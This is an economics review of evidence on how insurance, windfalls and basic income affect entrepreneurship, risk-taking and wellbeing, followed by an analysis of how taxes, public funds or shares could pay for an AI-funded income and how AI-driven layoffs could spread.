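Evidence from Finland suggests that more generous insurance doesn't always lead business owners to claim more. In 2011 the government let people who owned 30% to 50% of their company choose how much social insurance to pay for. Benzarti, Harju and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection in the Social Insurance Market for Entrepreneurs*, found that these owners cut their contributions by an average of 16%. If generous cover had encouraged extra sick leave, they should have taken less once their cover fell,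 but their use of benefits hardly changed. However, the insurance covered pensions, sick leave and parental leave, not business failure, and everyone kept a minimum level of cover.

### French founders who kept their benefits

Unemployed people in France used to lose their remaining benefits if they started a business, even if it soon failed. A reform that took effect in 2001 let them go back to their unused benefits for up to three years, though few people heard about it until 2002. If the business earned less than the benefit, the unemployment agency also made up the difference.

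These rules are close to the failure payment in the example. *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) points out that founders who were sure to earn more than the benefit gained nothing from the reform, and people who were sure to earn less had no financial reason to start a business. The protection was valuable only to people who didn't know how well their business would do.

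All unemployed people in France got this protection at about the same time, so Hombert and colleagues compared industries. Unemployed founders tend to open one-person businesses, which are common among taxi drivers and rare in film production, so they sorted 290 industries by the share of new firms that were sole proprietorships before the reform. From 1999–2001 to 2002–2005, the number of new firms grew by 12 to 14 percentage points more in the quarter of industries with the highest share than in the quarter with the lowest.

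The French economy slowed in 2002, which might have affected some industries more than others. But total sales did not grow significantly faster in the exposed industries, and the gap in new firms kept widening for years. The number of new firms also grew most in the industries where the share of founders who had been unemployed rose most. This pattern was absent in the four years before the reform.

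Insurance should attract weaker founders if ability varies widely, because the best will already have started businesses. If would-be founders are similar in ability, it should bring in many people who are about as good as existing founders but more cautious. Hombert and colleagues favor the second explanation because new firms in the exposed industries were no less likely than before to hire someone or survive for two years, and their founders were no less educated.

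These averages cover all new firms, but the reform accounted for only about one in eight of them in the most exposed industries. Hombert and colleagues can rule out a fall of more than 2.5 percentage points in the share of new firms that hired. A fall of that size would mean the extra firms were about 20 points less likely to hire than the rest. Since only about 20% of new firms in these industries hired anyone, the test can't rule out that the extra firms hired almost nobody.

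The best estimates are more encouraging. They suggest that the extra firms were about 7 percentage points less likely than the others to hire, but also 7 points less likely to close within two years. Jobs at new firms also grew by about 20% more in the most exposed industries than in the least exposed, which would be hard to explain if the extra firms had hired no one.

Much of this hiring replaced hiring at other small businesses. New firms created an extra 9,000 to 24,000 jobs a year in the most exposed industries, while existing firms with five or fewer employees grew more slowly and added about 8,000 fewer. That would leave a net gain of about 1,000 jobs at the low end and 16,000 at the high end, which counts every founder as an additional worker. The researchers found no statistically significant increase in combined employment at new and small existing firms.

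Output may have risen even if employment didn't. Workers at new firms produced about €7,000 more per year than workers at the small firms that were shrinking, and the reform did not narrow this gap. The comparison somewhat favors the new firms because the researchers measured productivity two years after those firms opened, when the weakest had already closed.

New firms in the exposed industries did not borrow more from banks, so Hombert and colleagues conclude that the reform provided insurance rather than easing a shortage of capital. This evidence is convincing for business loans, but the benefits also paid for rent and food in slow months. That support would not show up in a firm's debts, so some founders may have responded because they were short of cash. The protection also weakened founders' incentive to earn more. A founder with a €1,200 benefit whose business earned €500 a month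 got €700 from the agency. If she raised her earnings to €800, she got €400, so her total income stayed the same, although she could claim the unused benefit later. An unconditional income would let her keep the extra €300.

### Protection for people who have jobs

The French founders had already lost their jobs, so they gave up little by starting a business. Many people who received an AI-funded income would have a job to leave, so evidence from Denmark and Canada is more relevant to them.

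In Denmark, unemployment insurance is voluntary, and employees and self-employed people can join on much the same terms. Each year, about 0.8% of insured male employees became self-employed, compared with 1.5% of uninsured male employees. Cautious people are more likely both to buy insurance and to stay in a steady job, so this difference doesn't show that insurance discouraged self-employment.

To separate the effect of insurance from that of caution, Ejrnæs and Hochguertel (2014), in *Insurance, Entrepreneurial Start-Up, and Performance*, used changes to an early retirement program open only to members of unemployment insurance funds. Before 1992, men could wait until age 50 to join and still retire early at 60. Three reforms lowered the deadline to 32, so many men who might have joined later had to sign up at once to keep the option of retiring early. Joining also protected them against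 losing their income.

For men who joined because of these deadlines, insurance raised the yearly chance of becoming self-employed by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. The average yearly chance for all male employees was just under 1%. The insured founders' businesses lasted longer than those of uninsured founders, but were no more likely to hire and made similar profits. As in France, protection seems to have brought in founders who were about as good as the others.

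An effect larger than the average start-up rate is somewhat suspect. The estimate is valid only if the retirement deadlines affected start-ups only through unemployment insurance. A man who knows he can retire at 60 might also be more willing to spend his forties on a risky business, and the estimate would include that as an effect of the insurance. The estimate also covers only men who changed their plans because of a deadline, so the effect on the typical employee could be much smaller.

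People with jobs also worry that if they start a business and it fails, they will have to accept a worse job. Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2016) studied this in *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, using a change in Canadian parental leave. Mothers who gave birth on or after December 31, 2000 could return to their old job after a full year. In most provinces, those who gave birth a day earlier had to go back about five and a half months sooner. The extra months gave mothers time to try out a business idea without giving up their job.

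Gottlieb and colleagues compared women who had their first child within 60 days of the cutoff. They used fathers, who rarely took leave, as a comparison group to remove the effect of anything else that changed at the end of the year. Five years later, longer leave had raised the share of mothers who were self-employed by 1.9 percentage points, a large increase given that only 4.2% of all mothers in the sample were self-employed.

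Many of the additional businesses were incorporated and had employees. They were more common in industries where a trial period is especially useful, because testing an idea is cheap or many businesses fail. The effect was also concentrated among women from industries where people who leave to start a business earn less when they return. Both results suggest that fear of damaging their careers had kept some women from starting businesses.

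The same reform extended partial pay during leave from 25 to 50 weeks. Gottlieb and colleagues found that longer pay had little effect by itself, but they could not rule out that job protection works only when people also have some income. An AI-funded income would provide money without the right to return to an old job. If a founder failed and had to take a worse job, it could make up for some of the lost pay, but it would not restore seniority or progress toward promotion.

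### Workers who share their employer's risk

Employees also bear business risk, because they can lose their jobs when a company fails. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Robert Shimer argued in 1999 that unemployment insurance makes workers more willing to take productive but risky jobs. If so, a new company could attract staff without paying them much extra for the risk of being laid off.

Brazil provided a test in 2015, when the government suddenly made it harder for about 60% of workers to get unemployment benefits. Previously, people who lost their jobs qualified if they had worked for the last six months. From March, first-time claimants needed 18 months of work in the past 24, and second-time claimants needed 12 months in the past 16. Workers who had already claimed at least twice kept the old rule. The government eased both new requirements in July.

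Van Doornik, Fazio and colleagues (2020), in *Unemployment Insurance as a Subsidy to Risky Firms*, compared affected and unaffected workers at the same companies. They sorted the companies into ten groups by risk, based on layoff rates and creditworthiness. With each step up in risk, employment of affected workers fell by an extra 0.24 to 0.48 percentage points and their wages rose by an extra 0.08 to 0.18 points. Between the safest and riskiest groups, the difference is about 2 to 4 points in employment and 0.7 to 1.6 points in wages.

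Wages rose even as employment fell, which suggests that affected workers had become more reluctant to work for risky companies. If companies had simply wanted fewer workers because of Brazil's recession, wages should have fallen too. Investors seem to have expected this reluctance, since the shares of riskier companies did 1.2% to 2.3% worse than those of safer ones in the five days around the announcement.

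The lost protection was fairly small. In an earlier draft, Van Doornik and colleagues calculated that the average worker had about a 15% chance of being laid off with enough experience to qualify for benefits under the old rule but not under the strictest new one. Those benefits would have replaced two thirds of their pay for about four and a half months, so the expected loss was just under half a month's wages.

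In Austria, by contrast, wages hardly changed when benefits became larger or smaller. Van Doornik and colleagues suggest that workers care much more about having some protection than about having slightly more. An AI-funded income might therefore increase risk-taking more in countries where people who lose their jobs get little or nothing than in countries with generous benefits.

The Brazilian reform had opposing effects on new businesses. Affected workers became 3.4% more likely to start one, because an ordinary job now came with less protection. But new businesses had to pay more to attract staff, and people became 1.2% less likely to start one for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of local workers affected. Van Doornik and colleagues conclude that the second effect was stronger, so better insurance leads to more new businesses overall. An unconditional income would not depend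 on having had an ordinary job, so it could help new companies to hire without giving would-be founders a reason to stay employees.

The average quality of new businesses in Brazil rose after the cut, which suggests that insurance had been supporting some weak ones. The French and Danish results were different, perhaps because those programs protected founders directly, while the Brazilian one made labor cheaper for every risky company, good or bad.

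### Wealth that arrives whatever happens

The French, Danish and Brazilian studies are about insurance, because people got money only if they lost their job or their business did badly. A lottery prize makes winners richer whether or not their later choices work out. If greater wealth alone makes people bolder, winners should take more risks with their money.

Swedish lottery winners put a smaller share of their savings into stocks. *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences* (Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues, 2023) studied players who already owned stocks or mutual funds. Before the draw, these investments made up an average of 41% of their financial savings. A lump-sum prize of $100,000 lowered that share by about 5 percentage points, and it stayed lower for at least four years.

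The share of savings in stocks can fall without winners selling any stocks. Briggs and colleagues found that 11% to 31% of the increase in financial savings was in risky investments, depending on the year. Suppose a household has $200,000 in savings, including $82,000 in stocks, and saves another $50,000 of its prize. If it puts $10,000 of that into stocks, it has more money at risk, but the share of its savings in stocks falls from 41% to 37%.

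Briggs and colleagues explain the fall by treating future wages as a fairly safe asset that people can't sell. A young engineer with $20,000 in savings can put most of it in stocks, because her salary will support her if the market crashes. If she wins $500,000, her salary could replace a much smaller share of what she'd lose in a crash, so she has reason to invest more cautiously.

By the same reasoning, a prize paid in monthly installments should make people invest less cautiously, because it works like an extra salary. The Swedish data include 227 people who won monthly payments lasting 10 to 25 years. The share of their money in stocks rose slightly, if it changed at all, and the difference from lump-sum winners was statistically significant for the first two years. An AI-funded income would be more like the installments, provided it stayed steady when AI profits rose or fell. But this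 evidence covers only people who already owned stocks, and it is of little use for predicting whether they would risk their careers.

Moving to a new city for work is one such risk, because it may require paying a deposit and leaving a job before finding another. In OpenResearch's trial, monthly payments led slightly more people to move to a different labor market. Vivalt and colleagues found that this 1.8-point effect was largest in the first year. Recipients also became more interested in moving, did more to look for work elsewhere, and became more willing to take financial risks.

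The $1,000 a month could have encouraged moves by paying for the truck and the deposit, by making people richer, or by supporting them if they couldn't find work in the new place. The timing of the moves doesn't show which mattered most. People who moved in the first year may have done so because they had at least two more years of payments to fall back on, or because they had wanted to move for years and lacked the cash. A trial could separate these two effects by paying some people when they moved and promising others the same amount only if they hadn't found a job six months after moving.

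## How unearned income and paid work affect wellbeing

A lasting income might make people feel better, which could make it worth having even if it led nobody to start a business or find a better job. But people might feel worse if they gave up work they valued for more than the pay.

Researchers measure wellbeing in several ways, and money may affect each differently. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgment of how their life is going, often rated on a scale from 0 to 10. Daily mood is how often someone has lately felt happy, angry or sad. Mental health questionnaires ask about symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress. A nurse who has just paid off her debts might rate her life more highly but still feel just as worn out after a shift.

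Studies measure wellbeing on different scales, so they usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the standard deviation of life satisfaction is 2 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 0.2 points.

Gains in wellbeing can also fade. Suppose someone who lives on $2,500 a month starts receiving another $1,000 a month. At first she compares her $3,500 with the $2,500 she was used to. After a year or two, $3,500 may seem normal, and her satisfaction may return to where it started. Psychologists call this adaptation, or the hedonic treadmill. If she has adapted fully, the end of the payments should feel like a loss.

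### A gain that lasted one year

Vivalt and colleagues asked participants in OpenResearch's trial about their life satisfaction, their satisfaction with aspects of life such as health and standard of living, and their recent good and bad feelings. All three measures improved in the first year of payments. In the second year, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant. By the end, recipients scored slightly lower than the control group, though chance could easily explain the gap.

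*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes et al., 2024) found that the payments lowered stress by almost a tenth of a standard deviation in the first year and made it easier for recipients to afford food, but these improvements also faded. The researchers could rule out an average mental health gain of more than 0.028 standard deviations over the whole trial, but they gave the later years more weight, so this average mostly leaves out the early gain. They also found no effect on the health of participants' children.

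Before the payments began, participants with higher incomes had better mental health. If income alone had caused that difference, an extra $11,400 a year should have improved mental health far more than it did. The link probably exists partly because people who are depressed or ill find it harder to earn. Three years of payments may also improve mental health less than a lifetime of higher pay does.

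### Swedish winners and German recipients

Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that large lottery prizes in Sweden raised winners' life satisfaction for years but had less effect on their happiness and mental health. The gain in satisfaction was small. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 0.034 SD for each $100,000 won and reports that the prizes did not improve mental health.

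Bohmann and colleagues found much larger effects in the German basic income pilot. During the three years of payments, recipients' general life satisfaction was 0.35 SD higher than it would have been without the money, and their mental health was 0.31 SD better. They also felt a greater sense of purpose, but the evidence for this is weaker because recipients happened to start out with less of it than the control group.

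Overall, the German gains lasted. An index of mental health, purpose and life satisfaction was 0.38 SD higher during the payments and 0.36 SD higher 18 months after the last one. But recipients did seem to get used to the extra income. Their satisfaction with their income was 0.68 SD higher after six months but only 0.35 SD higher at the end of the payments, and the difference was no longer statistically significant six months after that. Satisfaction with work changed little in the first year and a half, then rose by about 0.24 SD.

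The German effect is much larger than the Swedish rate would predict. At that rate, and treating a euro as a dollar, the €43,200 that each recipient got would raise life satisfaction by about 0.015 SD. It may be fairer to compare yearly amounts. A $100,000 prize gives a 45-year-old about $4,140 a year for life, and the German payments were three and a half times that. This would imply a gain of 0.12 SD, which is a third of what the pilot found and below the bottom of its confidence interval (about 0.19).

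Some of the gap might come from how people answered the surveys, because people in the control group may have been disappointed not to get the money. Their life satisfaction fell by only 0.08 SD, though, while recipients' rose by 0.28 SD. The control group's mental health did not fall.

Uneven dropout is another possible source of bias, but it probably had little effect. All 107 recipients answered the surveys during the payments, which was a condition of getting the money, while only 71% of the control group answered all six. However, controls who missed surveys had started out with about the same wellbeing as those who didn't.

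Recipients who liked basic income might also have exaggerated how well they felt. However, their answers about work agreed with official records, and the payments did not increase their support for the policy. The researchers had planned to measure cortisol, a stress hormone, in participants' hair, but too few people provided usable samples, so the evidence on wellbeing is entirely self-reported.

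### Finland's survey

Finland's trial replaced unemployment benefits with an unconditional payment of about the same size, so any effect on wellbeing would come mainly from greater freedom and security rather than more money. Kela, the agency that ran the trial, surveyed participants by phone near its end. Recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 in the control group, and reported less mental strain.

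However, only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey, and Kela had no earlier survey for comparison. The difference could have arisen because people who were pleased with the payments were more willing to answer. If recipients had responded at the control group's rate, about a third fewer of them would have answered. If the other two thirds averaged 6.8, the same as the control group, that additional third would need to average only 8.2 to produce the whole difference.

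### Why the results differ

Bohmann and colleagues favor payment size as the explanation for the different results. The German recipients lived alone when the trial began, and €1,200 a month raised their household income by between 46% and 110%. OpenResearch's payments raised household income by about 40%, and the average household had three members, so the extra $950 came to a little over $300 each. A person who controls the whole payment can also use it to change their own life. German recipients spent more on travel, saw friends for 1.3 more hours a week, and felt more in charge of their lives. OpenResearch could test this explanation by looking separately at recipients who lived alone.

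Bohmann and colleagues also suggest that the American recipients lost some of the benefit by working less, but this can explain very little. Even if not having a job lowered a person's wellbeing by one standard deviation (SD), a 4.1-percentage-point fall in employment would lower average wellbeing by only 0.04 SD.

Starting income doesn't seem to explain the results. The American recipients were poorer than the Germans but gained less, even though an extra dollar usually matters more to someone with less. *Cash transfers* (2020), a review of studies from low- and middle-income countries, also reports a small improvement in wellbeing, which lasts for several years. Bohmann and colleagues cite the published version's estimates of 0.13 SD for life satisfaction and 0.07 SD for mental health. Many of the payments in those studies were small, though, so the review doesn't show what $1,000 a month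 would do for someone very poor.

Germany's safety net may help explain why its better-off recipients gained more. Nearly everyone there has health insurance, while 29% of OpenResearch's participants had none at the start, and 27% had skipped needed care because of the cost. An American recipient might spend the money on dental care, while a German could spend it on a trip with friends.

Recipients could also have worried about the payments ending. Miller and colleagues point out that OpenResearch's recipients had saved little and had taken on higher rents and debt payments, which they might have trouble keeping up. This could explain why they reported slightly more stress than the control group in the third year, but not why the gains had already disappeared in the second year, when recipients still had at least a year of payments to come.

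German recipients reported saving about €450 a month more than the control group, or roughly €16,000 over three years. Many of them probably still had some of that money 18 months later, so the lasting gain in wellbeing may come partly from having savings. A short program may therefore not be as good as a permanent one for people who need to spend the money as it arrives.

Pandemic conditions are harder to rule out as the reason the benefit faded. OpenResearch's payments began during the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 might have relieved more anxiety than it did later. But the Stockton pilot began before the pandemic. Evidence for Action's *SEED Fact Sheet* (2023) reports that recipients' psychological health improved before the pandemic, and Bohmann and colleagues list West and Castro's full results among those that show no lasting gain in mental health. If the benefit faded in Stockton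 as the pandemic arrived and in OpenResearch's trial as it eased, the time since the first payment seems a more likely cause than the pandemic. The Stockton evidence is weak, however, because few people took part and many dropped out.

Adaptation fits that pattern, but it doesn't always happen, since the Swedish and German gains lasted. Money seems to have a more lasting effect when people still have some of it or have used it to change how they live. None of these studies followed people with a monthly income for life, who would have more time both to make such changes and to get used to the money.

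### A job and its pay, separately

People with a large enough unearned income could quit their jobs, but they might lose more than their pay. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that employment also provides daily structure, contact with others, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. Unemployed people tend to be less happy than people with jobs, but this comparison can't isolate what work itself provides, because unemployed people are also poorer and unhappiness can make it harder to find or keep a job.

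In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues recruited 745 Rohingya refugees living in camps in Bangladesh, where they could not legally take formal jobs, and randomly assigned them to three groups for eight weeks. Their wellbeing index combines depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, and feelings of control and stability.

| Group | People | Weekly pay | What they did | Change in wellbeing index |
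|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 165 | 50 taka ($0.60) | A short survey | – |
| Cash | 165 | 450 taka ($5.30) | A short survey | +0.06, not significant |
| Work | 415 | About 450 taka | A short survey and three days of work | +0.21 |

The workers walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what 15 of their neighbors were doing, which took about two and a half hours in total. The pay was enough to at least double a refugee's usual weekly consumption.

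The work improved wellbeing by more than three times as much as the cash did, a highly significant difference. At the start, 78% of the sample had symptoms of depression, and the job lowered the chance of being depressed by 10 percentage points. Workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic and became more willing to take risks with real money, while people who got only cash did not. Life satisfaction rose significantly in both groups, so a survey that asked only about life satisfaction would have made the cash look much better than it did on the full wellbeing index.

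At the end, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week and asked them the lowest pay they would accept. Hussam and colleagues report that 66% were willing to work for no pay; a more detailed breakdown in the working paper gives about 70%. More than half of all the workers still preferred the unpaid job when the alternative was 200 taka, about the average participant's savings, for answering a brief survey. Nearly everyone who agreed to the extra week did the work.

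Some of the workers may have hoped the work would lead to another job. To test this, Hussam and colleagues gave half the participants a certificate they could show to employers, and it made no difference to their wellbeing. Six weeks later, the workers were also no more likely than the cash group to have a job or expect one.

The researchers were less able to explain why the work helped. A calendar of workdays had no effect, so knowing the schedule in advance was apparently not the reason. The workers had only slightly more conversations than the cash group, and the extra ones were on days off. The clearest difference was in how much people thought they mattered to their families. Men ranked themselves higher in the family when they worked and lower when they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. The work also seems to have reduced depression more among men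 than among women.

Because both groups got the same pay, the comparison isolates the value of this particular job, which was light and part-time, with little risk of dismissal. Participants otherwise spent about eight hours a day on naps and other idle activities. A full-time warehouse job might do less for someone who has friends to see and a garden to look after. Eight weeks is also too short for people to get used to a job or tire of it.

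### Guaranteed jobs in Marienthal

Jahoda's ideas came partly from Marienthal, an Austrian factory town where most people lost their jobs in the Great Depression. She and two colleagues published a study of the town in 1933. In October 2020, the public employment service chose the town for a program that guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months.

Participants had about eight weeks of training and then took either a subsidized job with an ordinary employer or a job in a new social enterprise, where the work included carpentry, gardening and helping elderly residents. They earned at least the minimum wage for the occupation, around €1,500 a month. Everyone who was offered a job after the training accepted it, although they could have refused and kept their unemployment benefits.

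In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025), the researchers sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose which member of each pair would start four months earlier. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the first group was working and the second had just begun training. The first group had much more structure in their days, more activity and social contact, and a stronger sense of shared purpose and recognition. Physical health changed little, if at all.

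Kasy and Lehner also surveyed 71 long-term unemployed people in similar towns without the program. The gains in life satisfaction and social status looked somewhat larger in this comparison, which suggests that participants still waiting to start already felt better because they knew a job was coming. Most of the benefits came only after people started work, and they had largely persisted a year later. The comparison between towns is less reliable than the one within pairs because the towns were not chosen at random.

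The program gave people both work and more income, so it can't show how much the work alone contributed. The extra income was fairly modest, at about €153 per participant per month according to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), also by Kasy and Lehner. That is unlikely to explain the change in people's daily structure and social contact, but it may have contributed to their satisfaction. The employment service also took much more care than most employers do to fit the jobs to people's health, interests and other obligations.

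### Employment, or what employment provides

The results from Bangladesh and Austria could mean that people need employment itself, because being paid shows that someone else values what they do. Or people may need the structure, social contact and status that employment usually provides, which they could also get from a choir, a sports club or caring for a relative.

Evidence from retirement favors the second reading. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from jobs felt about the same as before. Unemployed people who retire still have no job and may spend their days in much the same way, but others no longer expect them to work. The researchers concluded that unemployment hurts partly because it breaks a social norm.

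Retirement also brings a secure pension and ends compulsory job applications, either of which could make a jobseeker feel better. The table shows which possible causes of a difference in wellbeing each comparison mixes together.

| Comparison | Income | Daily activity | Social status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work or cash in the refugee camps | Same | Different | Different |
| A job now or four months later in Marienthal | Different | Different | Different |
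| Before and after unemployed people retire | May change | Much the same | Different |

The basic income trials don't settle the question either. OpenResearch's recipients cut their hours too little to show how people would feel if they stopped working altogether. Most of the German recipients kept working, so they had both the money and the benefits of work.

Economics for Inclusive Prosperity treats basic income and guaranteed jobs as complements. Cash gives people security and control, while a job gives them structure, social contact and status. By this argument, people who have been out of work for a long time may gain more from a job, and others may gain more from cash. The results from Marienthal and the German pilot fit this argument, but neither program offered both cash and jobs to similar people, as the refugee camp experiment did.

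The refugees' extra week also shows that many people will do a job they value without pay. It doesn't show that a hobby or a club would have been as good for them, because the task still came from an organization that had employed them for two months.

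## What changes when AI profits pay for the transfer

Donors paid for most of the pilots, and ticket buyers paid for the lottery prizes. An AI-funded income would take money from those who now receive it, such as shareholders in AI companies, or from the companies' customers. The payment raises the transfer, T, in the budget equation wherever the money comes from, but some ways of collecting it also lower the wage, w, or what that wage can buy.

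The income effect remains however the transfer is funded. Someone who gets $12,000 a year has the same reason to work a little less whether the money comes from a tax on computer chips or from a public fund. Shareholders would be poorer and might work slightly more, but few people own much stock. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for American stock ownership, on a scale where 1 means one person owns everything.

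### Profits that investors need and profits they don't

Suppose a company can build a data center for $100 million, and its investors could earn 8% a year elsewhere at similar risk. They will fund it only if they expect at least $8 million a year, which economists call the normal return. If the data center earns $20 million a year because the company has few rivals, the other $12 million is economic rent.

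A 50% tax on the rent takes $6 million and leaves $14 million, so investors still build. Shareholders bear the cost because the company was already charging the most profitable price, and the tax doesn't change which price that is. Since AI prices and wages stay the same, people keep as much from an extra hour of work as before.

A tax on all profit can stop some projects. A second data center might earn only $9 million. After a 25% tax on its whole profit, investors would get $6.75 million, so they would put their money elsewhere. With fewer data centers, AI services cost more and people who work with AI produce less per hour, which eventually lowers their wages. Workers would then bear part of a tax that the government collects from companies. If data centers replace workers instead of helping them, however, building fewer could keep wages up. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How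 Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, expect higher taxes on capital to reduce saving, investment and growth, especially if capital can move abroad.

A government could try to tax only the rent by letting companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, but not the interest on their loans. With a 50% tax of this kind, a company that spends $100 million on a data center saves $50 million in tax that year and later pays half of the data center's earnings in tax. Its investors receive half the profit on half the outlay, so their rate of return is the same as without the tax.

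Korinek and Lockwood point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that this works only if the government treats losses the same way as gains. Suppose ten AI labs spend $1 billion each, nine fail, and one earns $12 billion. Their combined profit is $2 billion. If the government treats the winner's $11 billion profit as rent and takes half, without compensating the losers, investors in the ten labs get back only $6.5 billion of the $10 billion they spent. Large AI profits may partly be compensation for taking a risk on which most investors lost money.

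The US already taxes above-normal profits more heavily than the normal return on new investments. Dynan and colleagues use rates of about 10% for the normal return on new investments and 28% for above-normal profits and income from existing assets. They estimate that if AI's gains went entirely to wealthy owners of capital, existing federal taxes would collect about 15% of the extra income, after allowing for evasion.

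### Taxes on chips, robots and AI use

Taxes on computing hardware or robots discourage companies from building more because they fall on new capital. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save them for a distant future in which AI systems own most capital and use much of what they produce for their own purposes. Until then, they prefer taxes on consumption, including AI services that households buy. They would exempt businesses, because a tax on a trucking company's AI raises the price of everything the company delivers.

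Consumption taxes also reduce the reward for work. If a tax raises all prices by 25%, an hour's pay buys 20% less, just as it would under a 20% tax on wages. Unlike a wage tax, a consumption tax is also paid by people who live off existing wealth. A tax on AI subscriptions alone would have a much smaller effect, because households spend little of their income on them.

Several recent proposals would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, reports three objections from the writer Dave Friedman. AI companies decide what counts as a token, so they could lower the count without changing the service. The price per token has been falling about 200-fold a year, so a fixed fee would soon be many times the price. A tax on domestic companies would also help foreign ones.

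Taxing a percentage of revenue avoids the first two problems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested taking 3% of revenue from model use, and Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo has suggested adding 10% to token charges. Foreign companies would still gain an advantage unless the tax also covered their sales in the country.

### Public funds and shares for individuals

A public fund receives profits as a shareholder, and how it gets its shares determines who pays. If it buys them at the market price with borrowed money, taxpayers carry the risk, and the public gains only what the shares earn above the interest. A $100 billion fund that earned 7% and paid 4% on its debt would net $3 billion a year, or about $11 per American adult.

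If companies donate shares, or a law makes them hand some over, the existing shareholders pay. A single unexpected transfer doesn't discourage investment already made. But if investors expect the government to take more shares later, they will treat the transfer as a tax on their future investments.

Public ownership has an advantage over taxing profits. Dynan and colleagues note that companies reduce their taxes to pay their owners more, so a public owner would share in the savings. The fund would also have to decide whether to invest in companies before they sell shares to the public. Private firms held 19% of American corporate capital by 2025, up from 8% in 2000, and a fund that waited could miss much of AI's growth.

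Governments could instead give each person a stake in AI companies, known as universal basic capital. Existing shareholders or taxpayers would still bear the cost, but individuals might control the money. Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, because ownership would then become concentrated again. That rule would also stop a 25-year-old from selling the stake to equip a business. Dynan and colleagues describe a compromise in which people could cash in their claims at certain points in life.

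| Route | Who bears the cost | Effect on investment | Effect on prices and wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on rent | Shareholders | Little | Little |
| Tax on all profits, chips or robots | Shareholders, and later workers and customers | Less new capital | AI costs more; wages fall if AI helps workers |
| Tax on households' AI use | Customers, and AI companies that can't pass it on | Small | AI costs more, so wages buy slightly less |
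| Shares bought with public debt | Taxpayers, if the shares do badly | Little, unless borrowing raises interest rates | Little |
| Shares that companies give up once | Existing shareholders | Little, unless investors expect a repeat | Little |

### Who earns the money as automation advances

The best source of funds may change as AI improves. Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which output, Y, depends on physical capital and on the instructions that operate it:

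Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

K includes ordinary machines, chips and robots. H is human cognitive work, and AI is software that can help with that work or replace it. All output becomes income for capital owners, workers or owners of AI software, so their shares add up to 100%.

| Stage of automation | Workers' share in the long run | Physical capital's share | AI software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI as a tool | Settles well above zero | Settles below 100% | Rises at first, then falls toward zero |
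| AI does some essential tasks alone | Settles well above zero | Settles below 100% | Stays high for longer, then falls toward zero |
| AI can do every essential task | Falls toward zero | Rises toward 100% | May jump, then falls toward zero |

In the last column, the owners of AI software receive almost nothing even when AI does all the work, because companies can copy software cheaply but need chips or a robot to run each copy. Once software is plentiful, hardware is the scarce input, and its owners collect most of the income. In the first two stages, the scarce input is the human work that AI still can't do.

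Growiec and colleagues conclude that a token tax might reduce inequality for a while but would eventually raise very little. They favor public stakes in capital, or a UBI that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income. Their framework makes no numerical predictions and leaves out many details, including market power. If a few companies kept control of the best models, they could keep charging high prices for software that costs almost nothing to copy.

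Wossnig's simulation makes that assumption, and its lasting surplus is rent on the AI companies' intellectual property. The two papers therefore differ on which companies will be worth owning or taxing, and the answer depends on how much competition AI developers face. A fund that owned both chipmakers and model developers would depend less on picking the right kind of company than a tax on only one of them would.

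The owners may also live abroad. In Growiec and colleagues' framework, a country keeps only the share of its capital and AI income that goes to domestic owners. When foreigners own more, incomes within the country can look more equal, but only because profits that would have gone to rich residents go abroad instead.

A worldwide AI boom would not by itself give every country the means to pay its residents. A British firm that pays an American lab to use its model, for example, sends part of the value abroad as a license fee. Wossnig finds that corporate taxes, robot taxes and token taxes largely miss this money. Britain could reach it with a tax on digital sales or a charge on the fee as it leaves the country, though British customers might pay part of either through higher prices. The United States has more ways to tax it because many of the labs' owners live there.

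### Why a UBI might not slow layoffs

A UBI gives people money to spend after they lose their jobs, but it may do nothing to stop companies from replacing too many workers with AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how this could happen. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but when that worker then spends less, most of the lost sales would have gone to other firms.

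In the model, replacing a worker saves s = w − c, where w is the wage and c is the cost of the AI. The industry's lost sales are:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here η is the fraction of the lost wage that the worker replaces through a new job or other support, and λ is the fraction of income that workers spend in the industry. With N equal firms, each firm loses ℓ/N in sales.

Suppose an industry has ten firms, and AI can do a $50,000 worker's job for $10,000. Automating the job saves the firm $40,000 (s). If the worker makes up 30% of the lost wage and would have spent half of the rest in the industry, the industry loses $17,500 in sales (ℓ), of which the firm that laid the worker off loses only $1,750. That firm gains if fitting AI into the job costs less than $38,250, but the ten firms together gain only if it costs less than $22,500. Because this cost rises steadily as a firm automates more jobs, firms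 acting alone replace 1.7 times as many workers as they would if they decided together, which leaves both workers and owners worse off.

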